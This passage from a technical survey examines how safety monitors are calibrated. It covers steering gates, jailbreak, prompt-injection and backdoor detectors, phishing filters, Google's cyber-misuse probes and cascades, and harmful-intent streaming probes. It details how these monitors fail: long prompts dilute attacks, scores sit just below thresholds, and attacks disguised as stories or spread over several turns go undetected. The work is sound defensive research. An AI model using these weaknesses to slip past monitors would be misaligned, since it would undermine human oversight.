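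This makes the result hard to apply to open inputs. Chatbot users usually type a mathematics problem without five solved examples, and the software wraps it in the same template as every other message. Such a prompt might resemble a TruthfulQA question more than the GSM8K test prompts did. The experiments do not cover this case, and they test the gates only on steering for truthfulness.

Being close to the steering data also doesn't mean that steering will help. LLaMA's accuracy on Natural Questions fell as the gate let more truthfulness steering through, even though the benchmark tests factual knowledge. A support check can show that an input is familiar, but a developer still needs another signal, such as a detector score, to decide whether to intervene.

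Other methods use distance to limit the strength of steering without abstaining. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) measures how far an activation lies from examples of the desired behaviour, adjusting for how widely those examples spread in each direction. The method sets a boundary at the 95th percentile of the examples' distances and applies the strongest steering that leaves the altered activation inside it. If no amount of steering brings the activation inside, the method uses the amount that brings it closest. An unfamiliar input can therefore still receive steering that COBRAS's support gate would weaken or remove.

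### MERA: steering only when accuracy improves

Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention (MERA) uses labelled questions to test whether steering improves a model's answers. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, train a linear probe to predict the model's error from its activations. They define the error as one minus the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. If the predicted error w·h is at or below a threshold α, MERA leaves the activation h unchanged. Otherwise it adds

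v = ((α − w·h) / |w|²) w,

which is the smallest change that brings the predicted error down to α. A higher predicted error therefore leads to stronger steering.

MERA can also abstain from a whole task. Using a calibration set separate from the probe's training data, the researchers try K values of α and measure how much each one changes the model's accuracy. A value qualifies only if the improvement is greater than

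ε + √(ln(2K/δ) / 2N),

where N is the number of calibration questions, ε is the smallest gain worth having, and δ is the accepted risk of a mistake. MERA uses the qualifying value with the largest improvement. If none qualifies, it does not steer on that task at all. With ten candidate values, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0, steering must improve accuracy by about 6 percentage points on 1,000 calibration questions, or about 12 points on 250.

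MERA is guaranteed, with probability at least 1 − δ, either to abstain or to choose an α that improves true performance by more than ε. The guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and later questions are drawn independently from the same source, and that each question's performance score lies between 0 and 1. Strictly, steering can change the result on one question by −1, 0 or +1, a range twice as wide, so the inequality behind the proof would need a margin twice as large.

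Hedström and colleagues tested MERA on spam detection, yes-or-no questions, sentiment classification and two subsets of MMLU. They used six models of up to about 3 billion parameters and two ways of reading each model's answer, for a total of 60 combinations. Accuracy rose in 24, did not change in 34, and fell very slightly in two. It did not change in 19 of the 24 combinations that used MMLU subsets.

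These results measure average accuracy on tasks with known correct answers, and each new task needs its own calibration. The researchers warn that steering for one task could reduce performance on unrelated ones. MERA has no support check, so it would steer especially strongly on an unfamiliar request that produced a very high predicted error.

MERA did worse in later tests by researchers proposing rival methods. Vogels and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B lost about half of its MMLU accuracy under MERA, and that Qwen2.5-1.5B lost about 83% of its accuracy on a multiple-choice test about coordinating with other AI systems. Losses this large should be very rare if the guarantee's conditions hold, so the data or the calibration may not have met them. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used MERA to reduce toxic language. In most settings, it reduced MMLU accuracy more than their own method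 did for the same reduction in toxicity. They varied α to compare the trade-offs, so their result is evidence about MERA's steering rule more than about its calibration.

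## Jailbreak detectors: thresholds set on curated prompts and used on real traffic

Researchers who build jailbreak detectors often set the threshold on curated prompts, which are tidy instructions from a published dataset, but real users write differently. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on curated prompts to allow a 5% false-positive rate, then measured how often the detectors fired on benign prompts from real users. They paired five detectors with four language models, and in 15 of the 20 pairings the false-positive rate on real users' prompts was above 10%.

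### The detectors and the test

Four of the five detectors use the internals of the model they protect. The linear probe is a logistic regression trained on the model's activations on 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. HiddenDetect computes the cosine similarity between a prompt's activations and a refusal direction, much as AltSteer's gate does. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients with those of known safe and unsafe prompts. Gradients describe how a small change to each of the model's weights would affect its output.

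The fourth detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), comes from *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). At each layer, MTK sorts 1,600 reference prompts, half benign and half malicious, by how close their activations are to the new prompt's. It then averages the positions of the ten nearest benign references. The average is 5.5 if those ten come first, and 9.5 if four malicious references come before them. An isolation forest, an algorithm that gives high scores to unusual inputs, combines the averages from all the layers into a single score. The forest is trained only on benign prompts, so a high score means that a prompt is unlike them, but not necessarily harmful.

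The fifth detector, windowed perplexity, is a simple baseline that measures how improbable the prompt's text is, without using the protected model's activations.

Zhang and colleagues set MTK's threshold on 200 prompts from Dolly, an instruction dataset from Databricks. On Llama-2, they reported that MTK detected 95% of one family of jailbreaks, with a false-positive rate of 5%. The false-positive rate was 2% on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about a bomb-shaped cake. But a quarter of MTK's benign references were prompts of this kind, so that test was not entirely new to the detector.

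Tehabsim and colleagues ran all five detectors on Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, chat models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used twelve published families of jailbreaks, with up to 500 prompts in each. They set each threshold twice, once on 200 Dolly prompts and once on about 1,000 benign prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of messages people sent to a chatbot. They kept the calibration and test prompts separate.

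### Thresholds from Dolly on real users' prompts

On other Dolly prompts, MTK's false-positive rate stayed near 5%, and it detected 92.9% of the jailbreaks in the family for which Zhang and colleagues had reported 95%. MTK therefore worked about as well as reported when the benign prompts came from Dolly. The table gives the percentage of benign ToxicChat prompts that each detector flagged at the threshold set on Dolly.

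| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6 | 11.6 | 27.2 | 25.2 |
| Linear probe | 19.8 | 12.4 | 16.6 | 16.4 |
| GradSafe | 7.8 | 11.0 | 30.4 | 26.0 |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 17.4 |

On benign WildChat prompts, 19 of the 20 pairings exceeded the budget. The exception was HiddenDetect on Mistral, which flagged few prompts of any kind and detected only 3.7% of the attacks.

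A threshold set on only 200 prompts is imprecise, so some of these overruns could be due to chance. Tehabsim and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they calculated that if Dolly and the user prompts came from the same source, the measured false-positive rate would stay below about 9% in 95% of cases. Most pairings exceeded that limit, even after a correction for the number of comparisons. Second, they set MTK's threshold on ToxicChat samples as small as the Dolly set. These thresholds gave lower false-positive rates than the Dolly threshold did, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number.

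Dolly prompts score lower than real users' prompts, so a threshold set on them is too low. For MTK and the linear probe, this may be partly because 300 of their 800 benign references also come from Dolly, which makes other Dolly prompts especially similar to the references. But windowed perplexity uses no reference prompts, and it also exceeded the budget on all four models. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though still not exactly.

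Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, found an even larger gap among detectors of prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker plants in text an AI agent will read. At its default threshold, the detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages, but it flagged 30.1% of the harmless records and confirmation messages that tools returned to agents in one benchmark and 66.9% in another. In the first benchmark, 69.1% of tasks included at least one such false alarm, which could stop the agent from finishing.

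### The cost of a correct threshold

Setting the threshold on ToxicChat brought the false-positive rates back to about 5%, but most detectors then missed many more attacks. The next table gives the detection rates for Llama-2 as percentages averaged over the twelve families. The last column uses a stricter false-positive limit of 1%.

| Detector | Mean AUROC | Detection: Dolly threshold, 5% | Detection: ToxicChat threshold, 5% | Detection: ToxicChat threshold, 1% |
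|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.935 | 96.5 | 57.0 | 12.5 |
| Linear probe | 0.950 | 95.4 | 70.5 | 36.3 |
| GradSafe | 0.937 | 77.5 | 69.7 | 22.0 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.893 | 62.0 | 48.8 | 7.9 |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.574 | 34.3 | 25.2 | 17.1 |

On Vicuna, the linear probe's mean detection rate fell from 76.5% to 40.3%. Much of the detection under the Dolly thresholds therefore depended on firing too often. A gate using the threshold behind the probe's 95.4% detection rate on Llama-2 would fire on about one in five benign user prompts, rather than the intended 5%.

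With the false-positive rate limited to 1%, the linear probe on Llama-3 had the highest mean detection rate of the four internal detectors on any model, at 41.6%. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, only about 4% of the prompts that probe flagged would be attacks.

### High AUROC with low detection

Windowed perplexity has an AUROC of only 0.574 on Llama-2, not much better than guessing, while MTK's is 0.935. Yet when both thresholds were set to flag 1% of benign prompts, windowed perplexity detected more attacks than MTK. It caught nearly everything in a few attack families and missed most of the others. MTK scored most attacks above most benign prompts, but seldom above the highest-scoring 1% of them.

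AUROC and detection rate differed widely for one family, known as SAA. MTK's AUROC for SAA on Llama-2 was 0.942, so on average only 5.8% of benign prompts outscored an SAA prompt. At the ToxicChat threshold, which gave a false-positive rate of 5.4%, the gate detected only 11.4% of SAA prompts because most scored slightly below the threshold. When Tehabsim and colleagues lowered the threshold until the false-positive rate reached 7.6%, the gate detected all of them. In a test set of 500 benign prompts, that change adds 11 false alarms. At a 1% false-positive budget, the gate detected no SAA prompts.

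A short calculation gives the lowest detection rate t that is possible for a given AUROC A and false-positive rate α. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate. Up to α, the curve can be no higher than t, and beyond α it can be no higher than 1. The area is therefore at most αt + (1 − α), which rearranges to

t ≥ 1 − (1 − A)/α.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.942 can miss every attack at a false-positive rate of 5.8% or less. At a 1% false-positive rate, the AUROC must be above 0.99 to guarantee any detection and at least 0.995 to guarantee that the gate detects half of the attacks. The highest mean AUROC in the study was 0.962, for MTK on Llama-3, which detected 17.4% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

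AUROC is more informative about detection at low false-positive rates when it is extremely high. *PromptShield* (2025) describes a prompt-injection detector with an AUROC of 0.998, which guarantees at least 80% detection at a 1% false-positive rate. The detector actually caught 94.8% of attacks at that rate. Among the older detectors in the paper's comparison, PromptGuard had the highest AUROC, at 0.874, but InjecGuard detected more attacks at a 1% false-positive rate (20.4%).

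A change to a detector can raise its AUROC but lower its detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. When Liu gave a small detector called Sheltron the user's request along with the text to check, its AUROC rose from 0.86 to 0.91, while its detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. Sheltron's documentation does not describe this use, so the detector may not have been trained on inputs that include the request.

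### Changing the reference prompts

A detector with a correctly placed threshold can still miss most attacks, because its scores depend on the examples used to build it. PIGuard, another detector in Liu's study, caught 95.1% of prompt injections in one benchmark and 2.1% in another, even though its threshold was set separately for each to give a 1% false-positive rate. Its training data included 1,116 inputs from the first benchmark.

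The reference bank plays a similar role in MTK. Tehabsim and colleagues drew new banks at random while keeping the test prompts and the forest's random settings fixed. Detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bank. The banks and test samples that MTK's published code selects by default were also unusually favourable. Among about 50 random draws for each model, the default had the highest mean AUROC on three models and the second highest on the fourth.

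The researchers then tested whether changing the bank could fix a specific weakness. They replaced 200 of the 800 malicious references with prompts resembling SAA, refitted the forest and set a new threshold at a 5% budget. As a control, they replaced the same references with ordinary malicious prompts. The table gives detection rates as percentages, each averaged over three banks.

| Model | SAA: original bank | SAA: control | SAA: SAA-like references | Other families: original bank | Other families: control | Other families: SAA-like references |
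|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 70.6 | 61.0 | 55.5 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 100.0 | 78.5 | 78.9 | 72.7 |
| Mistral | 43.8 | 35.7 | 32.4 | 47.2 | 41.7 | 9.5 |
| Vicuna | 1.1 | 0.9 | 100.0 | 56.3 | 55.9 | 49.2 |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the new references fixed the weakness but lowered detection of the other eleven families by six or seven percentage points. They also helped on Llama-2, where detection of the other families was about the same as in the control. On Mistral, the change made everything worse, and mean detection of the other families fell to 9.5%.

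These effects are hard to predict partly because of how MTK computes its score. With the original banks, SAA prompts had fewer malicious references near them than benign prompts did on every model except Mistral, so MTK could flag them only for looking unusual, not for looking malicious. Replacing references changes the positions recorded for every prompt, including benign ones, so it also changes the scores of attacks unrelated to SAA.

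If overall AUROC barely moves after such a change, a developer could easily miss a collapse in one family. At a 5% budget, 11 of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a model had at least one family of 50 or more prompts where the AUROC was 0.85 or higher but the detection rate was under 20%.

These detection rates are probably optimistic for a deployed gate, because the attacks were already public and nobody adapted them to the detectors. The false-positive rates may be too high or too low. ToxicChat and WildChat only approximate the traffic of any particular service, and WildChat's benign labels come from automated tools, so some apparent false alarms may be correct detections. But removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak changed the rates little. The results also count attack prompts whether or not they would have led to harm. In a manual check of 40 answers that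 an automated judge had marked as harmful, only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm. The researchers also had to adapt HiddenDetect, and GradSafe on every model but Llama-2, so the figures for these two are a weak basis for ranking the detectors.

### Backdoor detection: a baseline that moves with the task

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, detect triggered backdoors with a by-product of speculative decoding, a common technique for speeding up language models. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the main model accepts or rejects each one. If the main model gives token x a probability of p(x) and the draft model gives it q(x), the chance of acceptance is

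Σₓ min(p(x), q(x)),

which is 1 when the two models agree completely. When a trigger activates the backdoor, the main model departs from what the clean draft model predicts, and the acceptance rate drops. SpecGuard raises an alarm if the rate for a request falls far enough below the average for clean traffic.

But the average for clean traffic depends on the task. It was about 0.83 for GSM8K's mathematics problems but only 0.68 for news summaries, where a sentence can reasonably continue in many ways. A cutoff of 0.70 would be well below the mathematics average but above the summary average, so it would wrongly flag many ordinary summarisation requests.

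Clean and triggered requests remained distinguishable within each task, with an AUROC of 1.000 for mathematics, 0.979 for chat, 0.965 for code and 0.874 for summaries. Wen and colleagues conclude that the signal carries over to new tasks and only the threshold drifts, and they recommend resetting it regularly on recent traffic. This is convincing for the first three tasks. For summaries, a new threshold might not be enough, because a detector with an AUROC of 0.874 could miss every triggered request at false-positive rates up to 12.6%. Even on chat data, where the detector did well, catching 95% of triggered requests meant false-positive rates of 3.3% to 9.7%, depending on the backdoor.

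### Phishing detection: twenty times the budget

Privacy rules make it hard for organisations that filter phishing emails to collect and label their own legitimate mail, which gives them a reason to calibrate on someone else's data. In *CyberCane*, Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026) trained and calibrated several detectors on older public emails with a 1% false-positive limit, then tested them on DataPhish 2025, a recent collection of emails written by people and language models.

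The three conventional detectors had false-positive rates of 20.2% to 22.9% on legitimate mail from SpamAssassin, a collection from 2002. At those rates, a hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get about 2,000 false alarms instead of 100.

The researchers also tried a more cautious threshold, set at the highest score of any of the roughly 400 legitimate emails in the validation set. If the new mail had come from the same source, the expected false-positive rate would have been about 1 in 400, or 0.25%. The best conventional detector still had a false-positive rate of 8.9%.

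As with jailbreaks, correcting the threshold considerably reduced detection. A logistic regression on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) caught 99.7% of phishing emails while flagging 20.2% of legitimate ones. When Hakim and colleagues used the labels in DataPhish to find the threshold that flagged exactly 1% of legitimate emails, the classifier caught 65.7% of phishing emails. It still ranked these emails well overall, with an AUROC of 0.984.

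The change in legitimate mail caused the overrun. In a separate test within DataPhish, the researchers switched the phishing from human-written to machine-written but kept the legitimate mail from the same source, and no detector's false-positive rate exceeded 1.2%.

Their own detector, CyberCane, therefore leaves legitimate mail out of the score. It compares an email's embedding with those of known phishing emails and computes

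n = 0.65σ₁ + 0.35σ̄,

where σ₁ is the highest similarity and σ̄ is the average of the three highest. A few fixed rules, such as one for urgent language, can raise the final score. Legitimate mail affects only the threshold. The table shows false-positive rates on DataPhish at a nominal 1% budget for three sources of legitimate calibration mail.

| Source of legitimate mail | Word-frequency classifier | Embedding classifier | CyberCane |
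|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | 22.9 | 20.2 | 5.4 |
| CEAS 2008 | 8.8 | 10.6 | 1.4 |
| Ling-Spam | 71.7 | 93.6 | 26.9 |

CyberCane did better with every source but never met the budget. Ling-Spam contains messages from a single academic mailing list, and no method produced a usable threshold from such a narrow sample. But when thresholds were set on DataPhish and tested on the older mail, every method's average false-positive rate stayed below 1%. A developer therefore can't tell from the calibration data alone whether a threshold will be too low.

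Adjusting the threshold with unlabelled mail from the new source helped some detectors more than others. The researchers assumed that the scores formed two bell curves and treated the lower one as legitimate mail. This cut CyberCane's false-positive rate on DataPhish to 0.3% for all three sources, but its detection rate fell to about 62%. The conventional detectors still flagged at least 5% of legitimate mail when their thresholds had first been set on SpamAssassin or CEAS.

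## Google's cyber-misuse probes: thresholds set on short inputs and used on long ones

Longer prompts can also change a gate's error rates. Kramár and colleagues set thresholds for their cyberattack probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. One probe flagged 1.12% of short benign prompts and 82.14% of long ones. Another missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones.

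### How the researchers chose the threshold

Kramár and colleagues trained the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations for about 3,200 prompts, nearly all of them short. They then chose the threshold τ that gave the lowest weighted average of several error rates on a validation set:

L(τ) = Σ wᵢ eᵢ(τ) / Σ wᵢ.

False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on benign security questions 2. The researchers consider an occasional false alarm acceptable on a benign security question, such as how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017.

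However, the validation set contained only ordinary short prompts and short attacks, so the weight of 2 never affected the threshold. In practice, the formula was (50 × false-positive rate + 5 × miss rate) / 55, so one percentage point of false alarms counted as much as ten points of misses. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, each missed attack counts about 100 times as much as each false alarm.

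The test prompts differed from the validation prompts by design. None of the benign validation prompts involved coding, while all the short benign test prompts did. The researchers made the long benign prompts by adding code from related GitHub repositories to these same coding requests until each prompt was nearly as long as Gemini allows, so any rise in false alarms from the short benign prompts to the long ones must come from the added code. They made the long attacks from a separate set of harmful requests, placing each request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

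The table gives error rates as percentages. The last row is Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the researchers asked to classify each prompt.

| Detector | False alarms: short | False alarms: long | Misses: short | Misses: long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.69 | 99.13 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 0.0 | 9.98 | 87.88 |
| MultiMax, 10 heads | 0.3 | 7.76 | 15.31 | 0.4 |
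| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.12 | 82.14 | 9.51 | 0.0 |
| Rolling-window attention | 0.7 | 1.23 | 8.58 | 3.03 |
| AlphaEvolve | 0.1 | 1.72 | 9.74 | 4.76 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.17 | 9.40 | 1.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.58 | 6.06 |

On short prompts, every probe has a false-positive rate of about 1% or less and misses between 8% and 16% of attacks. A developer who saw only these results might well choose the ordinary attention probe, which misses seven in eight attacks in long prompts.

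### Why a maximum fires too often

A MultiMax probe has several heads, each of which gives every token its own score. The probe takes the highest score from each head, wherever in the prompt it occurs, and adds them up:

s = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ),

where yⱼ is the activation of token j after a small neural network has processed it, and vₕ holds the learned weights of head h. This design can find a short harmful request anywhere in a long prompt, and the 20-head version missed none of the long attacks. But every benign token also has a chance to set the maximum.

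Consider a probe with one head, and suppose that each benign token has a probability p of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. The chance that none of n tokens does so is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the gate fires with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is one in a million, the gate fires on 0.1% of benign prompts with 1,000 tokens, 9.5% of those with 100,000 and about 59% of those with 900,000. The rate rises only because the prompts have more tokens.

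Real tokens are not independent, so the formula tends to overstate the problem. If the short prompts average 1,000 tokens, the probe has 900 times as many chances to fire on a long prompt. From the 10-head probe's short-prompt rate of 0.3%, the formula would then predict a rate of 93% on long prompts, but the measured rate was 7.76%. Much of the code in a repository looks alike, so another thousand lines add fewer new chances than the formula assumes. The formula explains why the rate rises with length, but developers have to measure the size of the increase.

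The 20-head version did far worse than the 10-head one. This may be because heads can reach their maxima at different tokens, so pieces of code thousands of lines apart can together push the sum over the threshold. Luck may also have contributed, since copies of the designs that use a maximum varied widely on the test sets. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the copy with the lowest validation error.

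Raising the threshold helps only partly. In an earlier version of the experiment, misses had a weight of 1 instead of 5, which favours higher thresholds. The 20-head probe then fired on 23.4% of long benign prompts, still far too many, and missed 18.33% of short attacks, about twice as many as before. (The weights also affect which of the 100 copies wins, so the threshold may not account for the whole difference.)

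Short prompts also contain too little text to set a threshold for long ones. To keep the false-positive rate at 1%, the formula requires p to be about one in 100,000 for prompts of 1,000 tokens, but one in 90 million for prompts of 900,000. The validation set had 8,283 ordinary prompts. At 1,000 tokens each, they would total about 8.3 million tokens, so a token score that occurs once in 90 million would probably not appear.

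### Why an average misses long attacks

The linear probe averages its scores over all tokens, so it has the opposite weakness. If a harmful passage of m tokens has an average score of h, and the rest of an n-token prompt has an average score of b, the whole prompt scores

b + (m/n)(h − b).

Suppose the tokens in a 50-token harmful request score 10 on average, and all other tokens average −1. The mean score is 4.5 for a 100-token prompt containing the request and −0.9994 for a 900,000-token prompt containing it. A prompt with no harmful request would average −1. Scores for benign prompts vary by far more than that 0.0006 difference, so no threshold could separate the long harmful prompt from benign ones. For the long prompt to reach zero, the harmful tokens would have to average about 18,000.

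This calculation assumes that the harmful request doesn't change the scores of other tokens. But a language model's activations can carry information forward from earlier text, so code that follows a harmful request might also score a little higher. Any such effect was too weak to help, since 99.13% of long attacks were still missed.

Research on hallucination detection, which looks for false statements in a model's answers, has produced similar results. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares detectors that take the highest token score with detectors that average the scores. With the model Mistral-Nemo, taking the highest score beat averaging by 8.1 points of AUROC when answers were limited to 256 tokens and by 12.1 points when the limit was 1,024. Other differences between the two settings may have contributed to the wider gap. The AUROC figures also don't show whether a cutoff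 chosen on the shorter answers would trigger too often on the longer ones.

The attention probe uses a weighted average, with learned weights that favour the most relevant tokens. Kramár and colleagues write that this design overtriggers on long prompts, but in their results it never flagged a benign long prompt and missed 87.88% of the attacks. Dilution can explain the misses. Suppose each token of a 50-token harmful request gets 100 times the weight of an ordinary token. The request then has 84% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt, but only about 0.6% in a 900,000-token prompt. Weights large enough for every prompt in the training data can be far too small for a long one.

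This failure did not appear in tests where input length stayed the same between training and testing. On a group of academic datasets, where the training and test examples came from the same source, the attention probe ranked at or near the top. The study's overall score could also obscure the failure. With the earlier weights, the probe missed 92.21% of long attacks, yet its weighted test error was 0.94%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

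### Rolling windows and training on long prompts

The researchers' preferred probe combines an average with a maximum. For each head, it takes every run of ten consecutive tokens and computes a weighted average of their scores,

v̄ₜ = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ,

where vⱼ is the score of token j, αⱼ is its attention weight, and the sums cover the ten tokens ending at position t. It then keeps the highest v̄ₜ in the prompt.

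A harmful request of ten tokens or more fills at least one window completely, so the length of the rest of the prompt does not dilute it. A single unusual benign token usually shares its window with nine ordinary ones, so it is less likely to trigger the gate. It can still do so if it has most of the attention weight, and a long prompt has about 900,000 windows in which this could happen. The false alarm rate rose with prompt length, but only from 0.7% to 1.23%.

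The long-prompt figure is uncertain, because 1.23% of 812 benign prompts is only ten false alarms. That count is consistent with a true rate from about 0.6% to 2.3%. Kramár and colleagues also chose this design after seeing the test results, which could make the figures slightly optimistic.

Training directly on long prompts also works. An attention probe trained this way had 1.17% false alarms and 1.34% misses on long inputs, but it cost 22 times as much to train. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the training chips' memory, so the software had to keep moving data in and out. The extra cost would be a serious burden for a developer who retrains probes often or wants to compare thousands of designs.

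The researchers used AlphaEvolve to make such a comparison. AlphaEvolve is a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at one that also uses maxima over tokens. The researchers trained the final probe without long prompts, but AlphaEvolve had used some long prompts to compare candidates. The probe's false-alarm rate of 1.72% and miss rate of 4.76% are therefore weaker evidence that a probe developed on short inputs will work on long ones.

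### The two-threshold cascade

Kramár and colleagues also combined the rolling-window probe with a language model in a cascade. It uses two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, on the probe's score s:

- if s ≤ τ₁, the cascade treats the prompt as benign;
- if τ₁ < s < τ₂, it defers to the language model, whose verdict is final;
- if s ≥ τ₂, it fires.

The researchers' algorithm chooses the thresholds by sorting the prompts by probe score, starting with the language model classifying all of them. It then works inwards from both ends, assigning prompts to the probe. At each step, it picks the end that adds less error per language model call saved. The prompts left in the middle form the band that the cascade defers to the language model.

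The best cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives the share of prompts deferred to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. Using a language model less can reduce errors because the two detectors make different mistakes. For example, Flash flagged 14.09% of the short, benign security questions and the probe only 6.71%, but Flash was much better at recognising attacks disguised as stories. The error bars are wide, however, and the researchers chose the best cascade by comparing test results across thresholds, which probably makes it look slightly better than it is.

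A cascade can correct a probe's mistake only if the score falls between the two thresholds. If 20% of attacks score below τ₁, the cascade misses at least 20% of attacks, however good the language model is. Unfamiliar inputs can easily cause this, because a probe can give an extreme score to an input unlike anything it was trained on. In the averaging example, the long attack scored −0.9994 and ordinary text scored −1. A cascade that passes ordinary text without sending it to Flash would pass this attack too, even though Flash caught about 94% of the long attacks it was given. A MultiMax probe could make the reverse mistake and score a long benign prompt above τ₂, so that the gate fires without the prompt going to Flash.

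Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best rule for deferring from one classifier to another. If η₁(x) and η₂(x) are the probabilities that the first and second models classify input x correctly, and c is the cost of using the second, the system should defer exactly when

η₂(x) − η₁(x) > c.

A cascade with a fixed band uses only the first model's score to decide which inputs go to the second model. That score is enough if the second model is equally reliable on every input and the first model's confidence correctly ranks inputs by how likely that model is to be right. The ranking can fail after a distribution shift.

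Jitkrittum and colleagues tested this with image classifiers. They trained both models on data in which some classes had 500 images and others only 50, then tested them on equal numbers from every class. When the same share of images was deferred, a small network trained to predict when the second model would be right and the first wrong gave better accuracy than deferring on confidence alone. But in another experiment, a network of this kind overfitted its training data. They left inputs from outside the training distribution to future work, so the experiment does not show that a learned rule would recognise a kind of prompt it had never encountered.

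A simpler precaution would be to defer to a language model on every prompt longer than those in the calibration set, whatever its score. This would take a lot of compute, because the model has to process every token and these are the longest prompts.

### Deployment and unsolved attacks

Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed Google's deployment of cyber-misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. They do not specify which probe design or thresholds Google uses, or how often the probes fire wrongly. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the model's safeguards only in general terms, such as filters on incoming queries. Gemini 3 Pro had reached an early-warning level for cyberattack capability but not the critical level, and Google kept its safeguards in place as a precaution.

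The published error rates therefore come from test sets, whose long prompts are artificial and close to the maximum length. Many real prompts, such as a contract or a few source files, fall between the two lengths tested. The study also covers only user inputs, so it does not test whether a probe could catch a harmful answer as the model writes it.

Attacks spread over several messages remain difficult to detect. The rolling-window probe missed 26.25% of conversations that began innocently and became malicious, and it flagged 11.48% of similar conversations that stayed harmless. Flash missed fewer attacks (13.51%) but flagged more harmless conversations (19.67%).

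Disguised requests were even harder to detect. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each short attack as part of a story, and an automated judge checked that the results still led to harmful answers. The rolling-window probe missed 42.46% of these prompts and Flash missed 20.65%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

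Attackers may not need to learn from failed attempts. The researchers let an attacking model do so over up to ten attempts at each request, but it would have done better by making ten independent first attempts. With an improved prompt, a single attempt succeeded 26% of the time. If every request were equally easy to disguise, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 95% of the time (the same formula applies to long prompts setting off a MultiMax probe). The average success rate would be lower because some requests are harder to disguise than others.

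## Biology and deception probes: scores that mix subject matter with intent

A gate's score can depend on a request's subject as much as on its purpose. A vaccine researcher uses many of the same technical terms as someone who wants to make a biological weapon, so a probe that has learned to recognise those terms will fire on requests from both. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in probes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, although its tests on such misuse cover only chemistry and biology.

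### How one term can dominate the score

These are streaming probes, which score a conversation token by token so that a gate can interrupt an answer while the model is still writing it. Each training label, however, marks a whole exchange as harmful or harmless, without identifying the words responsible. The training method therefore has to combine the token scores into one result, and how it combines them affects which words the probe learns to score highly.

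One common method is softmax aggregation, which gives a token with score zₜ the weight

wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

and then takes the weighted average of all the scores. Suppose an exchange has 1,000 tokens, and one technical term scores 8 while every other token scores −2. The plain average is −1.99. Softmax gives the term about 96% of the weight, so the exchange scores about 7.6. Taking the maximum, as Google's MultiMax probes do, gives 8.

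With either method, a single word can make a benign conversation look harmful. Training can also encourage this when a term is common in the harmful examples, because giving that term a very high score can fit many of them and leave little to gain from learning other evidence of intent.

SWiM, an earlier streaming probe from Cunningham and colleagues (2026), averages scores over windows of 16 tokens, much as Google's rolling-window probe does over ten. But in training it weights the windows with a softmax, so the highest-scoring window still dominates.

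### Training on several windows at once

SC-TopK, the alternative from He et al., averages the eight highest-scoring windows and trains on that average. If one window scores 8 and the rest score −2, the average is only −0.75. The optimiser therefore has to raise the scores of several windows to fit a harmful example, and keep even the eight highest scores low to fit a benign one.

However, the windows overlap. Each token, except those near the ends, belongs to 16 windows, so one token with an extreme score could raise all eight of the highest window scores. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee that the evidence comes from separate parts of the text.

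A second change, which the researchers call segment variance regularisation, discourages isolated peaks more directly. For benign training examples, it adds a small multiple of the penalty

Σₜ pₜ(z̄ₜ − μ)² / Σₜ pₜ,

where z̄ₜ is a window's score, pₜ is a weight that grows with the score, and μ is the weighted mean of the scores. The penalty is large when a few high-scoring windows stand out from the others. The researchers leave it out for harmful examples, where the evidence may really be scattered, for instance between a first request and a later follow-up. Applying the penalty to every example gave worse results.

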